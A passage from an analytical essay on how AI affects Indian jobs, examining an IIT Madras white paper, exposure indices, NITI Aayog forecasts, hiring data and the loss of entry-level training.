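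Separating the reasons is useful because a subsidy for sewer robots and a retraining fund for support agents solve different problems. But the researchers match the response to the employer's reason for automating, while workers' needs depend on what happens to them. A sewer cleaner who loses his income to a robot needs help finding other work just as much as a support agent does. The scheme, as IANS quotes it, calls for supporting workers in transition only when automation is cost-driven, though the paper's general recommendation to pair AI adoption with transition pathways may also cover the sewer cleaner.

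Motives are also hard to observe. An employer who mainly wants to cut the wage bill has good reason to cite quality or new capabilities instead, especially if admitting to cost-cutting would create obligations to staff. Anyone using the scheme for policy would do better to check changes in headcount and pay than to ask the company why it bought the software.

### Whether any job disappeared

The researchers claim that "every job in our sample has had to be reimagined" and that none was simply eliminated or defended unchanged. Newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the paper. Madhyamam, in the Malayalam headline of *എഐ ജോലി ഇല്ലാതാക്കുമോ?* (2026), asks whether AI will eliminate jobs and answers that IIT Madras sees no need to worry. Amar Ujala, in the Hindi article *आईआईटी मद्रास* (2026), asks whether AI will take young people's first jobs. The researchers give little support to the reassuring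 reading. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026), they argue that a focus on entire professions can obscure how AI affects different groups of workers.

Even if the researchers had chosen their cases at random, a small sample would prove little. Suppose they had picked one job at random from each of the seven sectors, and AI had eliminated a third of all such jobs. They would still have had about a 6 per cent chance, or (2/3)^7, of finding no eliminated job. If they had picked 60 jobs at random and found that none had been eliminated, an elimination rate above about 5 per cent would be unlikely.

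The sample was probably not random, and some ways of choosing cases would exclude jobs that no longer exist. A researcher who visits workplaces to see how people use AI will meet only people who still work there, whereas company announcements and news reports can record a department that has closed. The researchers seem to have relied on such existing evidence, since they list fieldwork with employers and workers among their future plans. But reports of closures usually give the number of people dismissed and little detail about their tasks, so anyone classifying jobs by task may choose more detailed cases instead.

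Jobs that employers never create are even harder to find. Pokharna (2026), in *AI and the vanishing first job*, argues that companies are not eliminating jobs on a large scale but are hiring fewer people at entry level. He writes that "the layoffs may not come, but the offer letters may come more slowly". If a company that used to hire 500 trainees a year now hires 100, a researcher could accurately describe the redesigned job of every trainee there and still miss the 400 people who were not hired.

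The word "job" is also ambiguous. If a job is the tasks that one worker does for one employer, then a company that goes from ten support agents to two has ended eight jobs. But the researchers appear to mean a type of job, such as support agent, which survives as long as somebody still does a version of it. Their claim could therefore be true even if every employer in the sample had cut its staff by 80 per cent.

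Layoffs at the American software company Oracle show how much the two meanings can differ. The report that Huxiu translates begins with Rakesh, a 45-year-old employee in Bengaluru, who discovered one morning in March 2026 that he had lost his job. An Indian IT workers' union said that about 10,000 others in the country had lost theirs too. Companies lay people off for many reasons besides AI. But if the engineers who remain now direct AI systems, a researcher could truthfully classify software engineering at Oracle as reimagined, even though Rakesh could truthfully say that Oracle had eliminated his job.

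Historical evidence supports the researchers if they mean types of job. The economist James Bessen found that, of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 United States census, only the lift operator had disappeared mainly because of automation more than six decades later. But many of the surviving occupations shrank greatly, so an occupation's survival did not protect everyone who worked in it.

The telephone operator is a closer parallel to the support agent. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities' switch from manual to automatic telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by half or more soon after the switch. A decade later, former operators were less likely to have a job, and those who did were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Yet young women who came of age after the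 switch were about as likely to work as young women had been before it, because offices, restaurants and other employers were hiring. Operators continued to handle special calls for decades, so by CeRAI's standard the job had been reimagined.

It is also unclear what the researchers would count as a simple elimination. Almost any machine needs somebody to run it, repair it or deal with its failures. If that work counts as the new form of the old job, the claim will be true of nearly every technology. To make the claim testable, the researchers would need to set a limit in advance. For example, a job could count as eliminated if fewer than a tenth of the workers remain, or if none of them could do the new role without a new qualification.

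### Aiyar's objection and the researchers' best reply

Three weeks before the white paper came out, Aiyar described how he expects a task-by-task change to end. AI first learns to read documents such as invoices, claims and complaints, and then to draft replies, code and summaries. For a while, people normally work alongside AI. Then two customer-service agents with AI replace ten, and one controller replaces five bookkeepers. The employer stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so "the damage is invisible until it is done". The workers who remain often catch the machine's mistakes instead of doing the work themselves.

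That last stage is almost exactly CeRAI's definition of an AI-led job. Aiyar and the researchers largely agree about what the remaining worker does, but the researchers see a redesigned job for the two agents who stay, while Aiyar focuses on the eight who don't.

Aiyar's evidence for the sequence is weaker than his description of it. Part of it comes from companies that have automated a great deal, which are not a fair sample. He also asked seven chatbots which occupations AI would eliminate, change or spare, and he reports that they agreed on the order of events. The chatbots were trained on much of the same text, including many articles like his own, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than seven independent answers would be. He notes that none of them estimated how many jobs AI would create.

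Aiyar also cites IBM, where an AI agent now handles about 94 per cent of routine human-resources tasks. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had replaced the work of a few hundred people in that department, but that the company's total employment had grown because it used the savings to hire programmers and salespeople. The loss of routine HR jobs is what Aiyar would expect, but it didn't reduce employment across the company, although few of those who lost HR work are likely to have become programmers.

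The researchers could reply that they never promised stable employment. They write that AI "rarely replaces a job wholesale", which leaves room for large cuts, and their call for transition pathways would make little sense if they expected no cuts. They could add that Aiyar treats a series of separate decisions as a single sequence. An employer with ten agents and a good AI system can cut staff, but it can also take on more clients or offer a better service. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank went further than their customers or staff would accept and had to backtrack. Of the five reasons in the white paper, only cutting costs is meant to reduce the wage bill.

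They could also point to evidence from the wider economy. The government's Economic Survey for 2025–26, as The Federal reports, found that early evidence from advanced economies had begun to temper the more extreme predictions of job loss and offered some near-term reassurance to countries with abundant labour. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India’s Labour Market* also finds a limited risk of displacement in Indian industries that employ many people at low productivity. ICRIER's *AI and Jobs* goes further and argues that gloomy predictions themselves do harm by making employers cautious and young people pessimistic. If that is right, some companies may have frozen hiring before AI could do the work because they believed predictions like Aiyar's.

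This reply defends the white paper as an account of how work changes, but it doesn't show that the sentence about reimagined jobs is evidence on employment. The national evidence can't replace tracking the workers in the sample. Aiyar's argument is stronger on cost-driven automation in customer support, where PhonePe's cuts match his prediction. Elsewhere it is less clear who is right, because nobody has published the numbers needed to decide. For each case, the researchers would need the headcount before and after AI was introduced (including contract staff and unfilled posts), the change in output over the same period, and what the people who left were doing a year later.

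## How many Indian jobs are affected

CeRAI's researchers classified jobs but did not count them. Other organisations have published national and regional figures, which people often quote as if they all measured the same thing. An exposure figure estimates how many people work in occupations whose tasks AI could do or change. A forecast estimates employment at a future date under certain assumptions. A measured effect is the difference between what has happened to jobs or hiring and what would probably have happened without AI. Only measured effects are evidence that AI has already eliminated or created jobs, and few are available for India.

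### What the 4 per cent measures

One widely reported figure comes from an interview that Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the World Bank Group, gave to the news agency ANI in October 2026. He said that "slightly above 4 per cent" of Indian jobs were at risk of disruption from AI, compared with a share in the mid-teens in most developed markets. Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026) carries the interview. A day later the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi reported that AI had affected 4 per cent of jobs in India, though Mishra had said only that they were at risk.

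Mishra was speaking at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which gives a very similar figure: about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are in a high-exposure group, where generative AI is more likely to automate the work than to assist with it. The share in high-income countries is 14.2 per cent. Another 16.2 per cent of jobs in the poorer countries are in a medium-exposure group, where AI is more likely to help the worker. Mishra didn't explain how he arrived at the Indian figure, but it is probably the national value from the same data.

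The 4 per cent is therefore a share of workers, based on their occupations. It is not a forecast of job losses or a count of people whose employers use AI. In a workforce of nearly 565 million, that is about 23 million people, several times the number who work in information technology and outsourcing.

Those 23 million may also feel the effects sooner than others, so the disruption from AI could arrive before the benefits. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a background study for the World Bank found that workers in automatable jobs in developing countries are often online already, while many of those whom AI could help lack a reliable connection.

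### How researchers build an exposure score

Most exposure scores start from a list of the tasks in each occupation. Researchers rate how well AI could do each task and average the ratings. For a national figure, they count the workers in every occupation whose score passes a cut-off.

The task list usually comes from O*NET, a United States government database of hundreds of American occupations, based on worker surveys and expert reviews. For one common index, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Their main measure counts a task in full if the model alone would be enough, and as half if the model would need extra software built around it.

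On the insurance helpline, raters might give a score of 1 to greeting the caller, asking for the policy number and listening to the question. Finding the answer might score 0.5, because the model needs access to the insurer's records. Judging whether the caller is satisfied and passing on unhappy callers might each score 0. The six ratings then average 0.58. But if the last two tasks fill 70 per cent of the agent's day and the other four share the rest equally, the average weighted by time is 0.26. With a cut-off of 0.5, the agent's job counts as exposed only under the first calculation.

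Edward Felten and colleagues also use O*NET, but they start from the abilities an occupation requires, such as understanding speech, and compare them with ten applications of AI. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, instead used a Polish list of 29,753 tasks. According to Aix-Marseille University, the ILO's researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. They collected 52,558 opinions, about 18 per task, and compared them with the views of experts.

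The ILO then sorted occupations into "exposure gradients". According to the ILO text that eTrade for all reproduces, these are meant to separate jobs at high risk of full automation from those whose tasks are more likely to change. The World Bank's high and medium groups follow the same idea.

A lower cut-off gives a much larger number. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* classes around 22 per cent of the region's jobs as exposed because it includes every occupation that scored above the median of 583 occupations. That rule makes half of all occupations exposed by definition. The 22 per cent mainly reflects how few South Asians work in the upper half of the list, and it would barely change if AI became twice as capable across the board.

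The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published a similar share. According to Crowdfund Insider, the IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (2025), by Tristan Hennig and Shujaat Khan, puts about a quarter of jobs in the region's emerging and developing economies in the exposed group, compared with about half in its advanced ones. NITI Aayog quotes an IMF figure of 25 per cent for India, which it took from the Washington Post, and calls the exposure "high". Politicians could cite a respectable source for 4 per cent to calm people or for 25 per cent to support a new programme.

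Exposure scores also don't measure whether people use the technology. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, the group that includes India. The World Bank found that this gap in use was far wider than the gap in exposure. It also cautions that the scores depend on judgement, describe jobs as they are now, and omit any new tasks that AI creates.

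### Why foreign task lists mislead

An index that uses O*NET assumes that an Indian accounts clerk does the same tasks as an American one. The ILO's index uses Polish workers as the reference instead. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, in *Disruption without dividend*, tested this kind of assumption with surveys of workers' skills. They found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the main targets of generative AI, even in occupations that the index classes as highly exposed.

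An American accounts clerk might reconcile figures in software and write to suppliers about discrepancies, while a clerk at a small Indian wholesaler might copy bills into a ledger, collect cash and take it to the bank. If so, the score for the American job overstates how much of the Indian clerk's work a chatbot could do.

In outsourcing, American scores could instead understate how exposed Indian jobs are to AI. Western companies often send India only the most standardised part of a job, so an Indian employee may process claims forms all day while her American counterpart also visits clients and negotiates. Lowering every Indian score by the same amount would therefore not fix the problem.

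Job titles also make exposure harder to measure. Until about 2021, India's Periodic Labour Force Survey seems to have recorded many people who ran a small shop alone as managers. The number of self-employed managers has since fallen by about 18 million, and Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the survey now classes many such people as service and sales workers. An index designed around American managers, who oversee budgets and staff, would have given these shopkeepers the wrong score for years, then changed it even though their work stayed the same. Ahmed and colleagues avoid most of this problem by limiting their analysis of exposure and job growth to wage earners, but this leaves out the self-employed, who are more than a third of India's non-farm workers.

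The main indices rank occupations fairly similarly. The World Bank compared six versions and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ahmed and colleagues compared two O*NET-based indices with Anthropic's data on how people use its AI, and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.84. It is safe to conclude that software developers are more exposed than bricklayers. But the indices share much of the same task data, and Anthropic also sorts its users' conversations by O*NET task, so the agreement is weak evidence that the tasks are right for India.

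ICRIER's *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market* uses Indian data on industries, workers and occupations to assess four groups of sectors, rather than giving the whole country a single score. It considers both how exposed each group is and how well it could adjust. In the low-productivity sectors, the researchers see little displacement for now and worry more that workers will miss out on the gains. They expect manufacturers to automate selectively and add more services to what they sell. In knowledge-intensive services, AI may assist workers, but perhaps only those with advanced training. These judgements are useful for showing the direction of change, but they can't be added up into a number of jobs.

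### NITI Aayog's forecasts for 2031

NITI Aayog's 2025 roadmap gives job numbers for only two industries, technology services and customer service. NITI Aayog prepared the roadmap with the consultancy BCG and Nasscom, and applied the same two scenarios to both industries.

| Industry | Employment in 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology services | 7.5 to 8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
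| Customer service | 2 to 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The roadmap draws partly on BCG's observations of more than 35 pilot projects with clients, in which generative AI raised productivity in software development by 10 to 20 per cent overall. The gain was 15 to 25 per cent in writing code, testing and documentation, but at most 10 per cent in working out what the client needs and in deployment. It could reach 50 or 60 per cent for simple applications such as dashboards. NITI Aayog expected a gain of less than 10 per cent in running networks and infrastructure.

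NITI Aayog's summary gives the employment figures without a calculation, but they can be checked against the pilots. The starting point is 7.75 million workers. If output per worker rose by 20 per cent and the industry sold the same amount of work as in 2023, it would need about 6.5 million people. Employment would fall to 6 million only if AI raised productivity further or India lost business. Reaching 10 million with the same productivity gain would take 55 per cent more output than in 2023, or growth of about 5.6 per cent a year. The optimistic scenario therefore depends mainly on demand growing. Judged by the pilots, the pessimistic scenario looked a little too gloomy, but coding agents have since improved so much that it may now be realistic.

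In the roadmap's foreword, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog warns that technology services could lose 1.5 million jobs, but says the sector could also add as many as 4 million. The roadmap's scenarios imply a gain of only 2 to 2.5 million over 2023. Four million is the gap between the good and bad outcomes for 2031, so Ghosh may be measuring the loss from today but the gain from the bad outcome. The roadmap also puts technology services at 13 per cent of India's workforce, which would be more than 70 million people. Its own headcount works out at about 1.3 or 1.4 per cent, so the 13 per cent figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

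The number of people who now work in India's technology industry is uncertain. Nasscom's 2025 count is 5.8 million, including outsourcing, while NITI Aayog gives at least 7.5 million for technology services alone in 2023. The two presumably define the industry differently, but the gap between them is larger than the 1.5 million jobs that the foreword warns India could lose.

The expert council that helped with the roadmap's forecast included senior people from Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree, IBM and the call-centre company Teleperformance. These companies know the work very well, but they would also benefit if the state paid to train their staff. The roadmap uses its two scenarios to argue for a national programme to train AI talent. The companies' interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a wide gap between acting and not acting helps to make the case for that programme.

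### Employment so far

Ahmed and colleagues matched exposure scores to the government's labour force survey to see which of about 70 non-farm wage occupations had grown between 2018–19 and 2025. Paid employment, apparently measured as a share of the working-age population, rose by 1.2 or 1.6 percentage points in the least exposed fifth, depending on the index, and by 0.6 points in the most exposed fifth. Moderately exposed occupations barely grew.

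India added about 2.4 million software, database and network professionals, and 2.7 million in business, finance and sales. More surprisingly, it also added 740,000 keyboard operators (typists and data-entry clerks), whose work looks to be among the easiest office work to automate.

These figures are decent evidence that AI had not wiped out India's exposed occupations by 2025, but they are weak evidence about the effect of AI. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so rapid early growth could hide a later slowdown. The figures also don't show how many software jobs India would have added without AI.

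Changes in pay are just as hard to interpret. Median real wages for technicians and associate professionals, a broad group below full professionals, fell by about 20 per cent, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest that AI and other technologies may have reduced demand for them. But India also added around 3 million of these workers. Lower demand alone would normally reduce both pay and employment, so a growing supply of qualified people, or a change in who does these jobs, probably explains part of the fall in pay.

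Company headcounts are more up to date than surveys but harder to connect with AI. In the three months to September 2025, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) shrank by 19,755 people to 593,314, while Infosys grew by 8,203 to 331,991, although the two sell similar services to similar clients and could buy the same AI. TCS had announced job cuts that July, which its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed to mismatched skills and trouble finding projects for some staff rather than productivity gains from AI. A fall in headcount can also reflect lost contracts, more subcontracting or staff who leave without being replaced, and companies rarely publish enough to tell these causes apart. The totals also include staff outside India.

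### Hiring so far

Job advertisements offer a better test, because researchers can compare many occupations month by month. The largest study covering India, in the IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific, used about 40 million online job postings from 19 economies, up to April 2026. According to *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee 2026, in Korean), IMF economists compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same country, industry and month, and allowed for whether people could do the job from home. Before ChatGPT, postings for the two groups moved almost together. In 2024 and 2025 the more exposed group fell behind, and the gap reached nearly 10 per cent.

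Divya Kirti, an IMF economist who presented the work, described the 10 per cent fall in employer demand for more exposed occupations since ChatGPT's launch as a fall relative to less exposed occupations, according to a Chinese-language report, *IMF談亞洲徵才* (林, 2026). *Shifts in labour market* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, presents it as a fall in demand for the more exposed occupations themselves. If postings for less exposed jobs rose by 20 per cent and postings for more exposed jobs by 8 per cent, the relative fall would be 10 per cent even though employers were advertising more of both.

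The IMF's comparison rules out many alternative explanations, such as a recession in one country or a bad year for one industry, but not all of them. Many companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back, which would also make programming jobs fall behind other jobs in the same industry. The similar trends before November 2022 make AI a more likely cause but don't rule out overhiring.

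According to Lee, the gap appeared when AI could manage tasks of about an hour and did not widen once it could manage tasks of about a day. The IMF concluded that AI was changing work more than eliminating it. Slow adoption could also explain the pattern, since only about 6 per cent of firms ask for AI skills in their job advertisements. Those firms increased hiring faster, including for exposed occupations, but companies that are already growing may be more likely to invest in AI.

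The economists also warned, according to Business Standard, that a stable gap doesn't mean the risk has passed, because lower hiring takes time to affect employment. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 15 per cent of them leave each year, and employers normally hire 15,000 replacements. If employers cut hiring by 10 per cent and keep it at that level, without dismissing anyone, the occupation has 98,500 workers after one year and about 94,400 after five, and eventually settles at 90,000.

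The IMF's figure is an average for 19 economies, and India's may differ. Business Standard notes that India, Indonesia and the Philippines have some protection because so many of their people work in agriculture. This protects total employment more than it protects workers in office jobs such as accounting.

World Bank economists studied South Asia using job postings from about 196,000 firms. They compared firms whose jobs were fairly exposed to AI (the 75th percentile of exposure) with firms whose jobs were less exposed (the 25th percentile), and found that postings fell by 1.6 per cent more at the exposed firms after ChatGPT's release. The effect was larger at multinationals' South Asian offices and at suppliers with foreign customers than at local firms. This matters for India's outsourcing industry because multinationals can move or automate work across borders more easily than local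 firms can.

The World Bank also reports a fall of about 20 per cent in monthly listings for the South Asian white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and where it can readily substitute for people. The two results are compatible because one compares whole firms, most of which advertise many kinds of job, while the other covers only the occupations where the damage should be greatest. For India, the World Bank cites research that found a fall in postings for the same type of white-collar work. Across 84 economies, however, the average effect outside high-income countries was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The losses in South Asia look real but limited to a narrow range of jobs.

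Freelance work may give an early warning of AI's effect on jobs. One large online platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. The figure probably exaggerates the effect on call-centre staff, because clients can drop freelancers at short notice, while outsourcing companies work under long contracts. Other studies cited by the World Bank found that AI had no effect on outsourcing, or suggested that it could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive.

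### An earlier wave of AI hiring

*AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) studied about 15.5 million service-sector job advertisements posted on India's largest jobs website from 2010 to 2019, before generative AI. "AI" then mostly meant machine learning that made predictions, such as which borrowers would default. The share of advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 0.37 per cent in 2015 to 1.03 per cent in 2019.

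The researchers studied how a company's other hiring changed after it started recruiting AI specialists. A simple comparison could mislead, because a company might hire AI staff and cut other jobs for some unrelated reason. They therefore measured how closely the mix of occupations each office was recruiting for in 2010 matched later AI patents. Offices with a closer match became more likely to hire AI specialists because of the work they were already recruiting for before the technology took off.

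Researchers found that each 1 per cent increase in the growth rate of AI vacancies reduced growth in other vacancies at the same office by 3.61 percentage points between 2010–12 and 2017–19. Growth in the typical wage offer fell by 2.6 percentage points. Managers and professionals, including engineers, lost the most. At the level of whole districts, however, they found no statistically significant effect on hiring or employment.

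Copestake and colleagues give two possible reasons for the district result. Other companies in the district may have hired enough people to make up the difference, or AI may still have been too rare to affect a whole district. The second reason could easily be out of date, so it would be a mistake to take comfort from the result. The study also left out the IT industry, which produces AI as well as using it, so we can learn little from it about the companies Indians worry about most today.

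### Comparing the estimates

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once each figure has its proper denominator.

| Figure | Share or change in what | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly above 4% (Mishra) | Indian jobs at risk of disruption | Exposure |
| About 22% (World Bank) | South Asian jobs in occupations above the median score | Exposure |
| 1.5 to 2 million fewer (NITI Aayog) | Indian technology-services jobs by 2031, business as usual | Forecast |
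| Nearly 10% lower (IMF) | Asian job postings in more exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones | Measured effect |
| About 20% lower (World Bank) | Monthly South Asian listings for the most replaceable white-collar work | Measured effect |

In NITI Aayog's pessimistic scenario, technology and customer services together lose between 1.7 and 2.7 million jobs, roughly a tenth of the 23 million that Mishra's figure implies are at risk. The two estimates are compatible because the forecast covers only two industries and most exposed workers would keep their jobs even in a bad scenario.

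The World Bank's 20 per cent hiring effect can't reliably be applied to all 23 million exposed jobs. The Bank measured it among online advertisements, which mostly come from formal employers in cities, and many of the 23 million workers probably found their jobs through a relative or a contractor. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6 million jobs, but this means very little as a national estimate.

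The estimates also refer to different generations of AI. Eloundou and colleagues asked their raters about the language models of 2023, and a task that no model could shorten then may now take an AI agent a few minutes. Scores that include more recent capabilities would probably be higher, especially for software and other computer work, but would be unlikely to change much for masons.

### What Indian data would have to record

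Ahmed and colleagues want India to survey workers in a range of occupations about what they do and how they use AI. This would be the most direct way to fix the O*NET problem. Because a list of tasks wouldn't be enough, as the helpline example shows, the survey would also need to record the hours spent on each task and whether the worker uses AI for it, checks AI's output or no longer does it at all.

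The survey should record tasks separately from AI's ability to do them, because AI changes faster than the tasks do. A record of only whether a job was "exposed" would be out of date within months. With a good list of Indian tasks and hours, researchers could rate the same tasks again whenever a much better model came out, without repeating the interviews.

The labour force survey is too coarse for this purpose. It identifies occupations only in broad groups, and it changed its classification in 2021 and its sampling in 2025, just when a consistent series would have been most useful. It also covers few of the relevant workers. Copestake and colleagues note that the 2017–18 round included about 12,000 service workers, while the jobs website they used had more than two million service vacancies in 2018.

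If one in a hundred workers is in technology and outsourcing, a random sample of 50,000 workers would include about 500 of them. Split evenly among 20 occupations, that is 25 people each, far too few to detect a 10 per cent change. Researchers would have to interview extra people in the exposed occupations and then weight the results to represent the country. They should also re-interview the same people, including those who have left the industry, because with a fresh sample each year they could see that there were fewer support agents but not where those who left had gone.

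Worker surveys would still miss how many posts companies left unfilled and how much work they moved to contractors or software. Companies know this, but few publish it. A short compulsory form for large employers could cover headcount, contract staff, vacancies and output by occupation, and the dates they introduced AI. Small and informal businesses couldn't reasonably fill in such a form, so interviews would remain the main source for most of India's workforce.

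## Entry-level work as training

A company that hires fewer graduates this year may be short of experienced people in ten years. According to Deshmukh, CeRAI's researchers think AI poses a particular risk to how Indian employers recruit and develop young staff. They reason that junior employees learn judgement by doing routine work, which AI is now taking over. Companies will therefore run short of people who can review, supervise and decide, unless they redesign junior jobs so that people learn another way.

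In a passage quoted by Webindia123, the researchers compare junior jobs to an apprenticeship. The tasks are "individually low-value" but "collectively teach the judgement a worker later needs in a senior role". IANS reports that this leaves employers with the question of how they will develop their future reviewers, supervisors and experts.

The argument depends on companies still needing those experts. If AI becomes reliable enough to review its own work, employers may hardly notice that nobody served an apprenticeship. Coding agents have improved so quickly that a manager could reasonably bet on this. But the bet is riskier than continuing to train people, because unneeded training only wastes some salaries, while a shortage of people with ten years of experience can't be fixed quickly.

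### What people learn from routine work

The white paper's three examples of work that AI can take over (password resets, basic contract checks and routine code) probably differ a good deal in what they teach. Someone who resets passwords learns to verify callers' identities and has little left to learn after a few weeks. A junior lawyer who reads a hundred ordinary supply contracts learns to notice when one has no limit on liability. A programmer who writes routine code gets practice at finding their own mistakes, and finding mistakes is much of what a senior engineer does with other people's code.

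Surgery offers good evidence that people learn less when a machine leaves them nothing to do. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) studied trainees in American hospitals that had introduced surgical robots. In open surgery the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee takes part. The robot lets the surgeon operate almost alone, and Beane found that most trainees spent the operation watching and got too little practice. A minority became skilled anyway, by specialising early, practising on simulators, watching videos, and operating with less supervision than the official programme called for.

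Indian IT companies have never relied on client work alone to train new staff. Infosys, for example, trains new graduates for months at a campus in Mysuru before it assigns them to projects. Such courses could expand as routine work disappears. They teach programming languages well, but they are less likely to teach someone which warnings on a particular bank's system are urgent.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Takes On More Than a Third of Entry-Level Work in India* (2026) covers a study, apparently by the IT company Cognizant and the education company Pearson, of how much routine work AI has already taken over. A Malayalam report from June 2026 in Madhyamam gives the share as about 37 per cent, against 33 per cent worldwide, but describes it as a share of entry-level jobs. The difference matters because if AI does 37 per cent of the work of ten trainees, the company might keep all ten and give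 them something else to do, or manage with six or seven. Cognizant sells AI services and Pearson sells training, so both gain if employers believe that junior work is changing fast.

### Learning with an AI assistant

AI might also teach workers, and the most encouraging evidence comes from customer support, one of the industries CeRAI's researchers worry about. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an AI assistant. It suggested replies during live chats, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Some agents got the assistant months before others, so the researchers could compare people with and without it at the same time.

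Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents who had used the assistant for two months performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who had never had it.

The agents seem to have learned something from the assistant's suggestions rather than just relying on the software to do the work. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they first got it, and the improvement was larger for those who had used it longer. The developers had based the suggestions on the company's best agents.

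Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a less encouraging result in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), based on an experiment at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be why they learned more.

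People in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain its code, or asked only about concepts, scored 65 per cent or more on average, while those who handed over the whole task scored below 40 per cent. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of using the assistant, so the more capable or curious programmers may have been the ones who asked questions.

A larger experiment suggests that the design of the tool does matter. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when pupils then took an exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints written by teachers instead of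 answers, raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm to exam results.

Differences in working conditions may help explain why the support study and the programming experiment had different results. Support agents repeated similar conversations for months, with good examples in front of them, and stayed responsible for every reply. The programmers worked with something new only once and could avoid thinking about it. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether they would have caught up within a year.

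Indian companies should worry most about AI that handles routine queries from start to finish, because new support agents then never see an easy one. If AI handles 95 per cent of queries, which is Aiyar's figure for two Indian chatbot companies, new agents start with only the hardest 5 per cent. Neither study covers this case. The assistant in the 2025 study used a much older generation of AI, which made suggestions because it could not do the whole job.

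### Why a company may train too few people

Even a company that expects a shortage of experts may leave the training to somebody else. Much of what a young engineer learns is useful to any employer in the industry, so a rival can wait until she is trained and offer her more money.

Routine work has helped to hide this problem, because trainees paid for part of their own training by doing it. Suppose a trainee costs a company 500,000 rupees a year in pay and supervision, and does routine work worth 450,000. Two years of training then cost the company 100,000 rupees. If she stays for the next three years, she brings in 600,000 rupees more than she costs. If half of all trainees leave as soon as they finish, the company can still expect to gain an average of 300,000 rupees per trainee, which is more than the 100,000 it spent on training.

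Now suppose AI does the same routine work so cheaply that the trainee's contribution is worth only 300,000 rupees a year. Two years of training then cost 400,000 rupees, but the expected gain is still 300,000, so the company stops hiring trainees. A trained engineer would still be worth 600,000 rupees to the industry, counting what she and her new employer gain if she leaves. To break even, the company would now have to keep two trainees in three, up from one in six before AI.

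Actual departure rates are high enough for this to matter. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, reports that 13.3 per cent of Tata Consultancy Services staff left over twelve months. If trainees left at the same rate, about a quarter would be gone after two years and about half after five.

Economists have known of this problem, and of some ways around it, for decades. Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that trainees pay for general skills by accepting low wages. Large Indian IT companies have started most engineers on roughly 300,000 to 400,000 rupees a year for more than a decade, so there may not be much room to pay them less. Employers can also ask trainees to sign a bond. In 2025 India's Supreme Court upheld a contract under which an employee of Vijaya Bank owed 200,000 rupees for leaving within three years. Bonds protect the employer's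 investment but also trap people in bad jobs.

A shortage of experienced engineers might eventually correct the problem. If every company stops training, experienced engineers become expensive, and a company that can keep its trainees gains more from them. But rivals then have more reason to poach those trainees, and new ones take years to become useful.

Companies can meanwhile hire skills from outside. TCS spent 6.8 per cent of its revenue on subcontractors in the three months to September 2026, up from 5.9 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Business Standard's *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand* (2026). American visa restrictions may explain some of the subcontracting, and it doesn't prove that TCS is neglecting training. TCS staff spent 17.1 million hours on learning in the same quarter, about 29 hours each, but that figure covers the whole workforce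 and doesn't show what anybody learned.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

If companies no longer need juniors for routine work, employment should fall first among the young. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages within each group.

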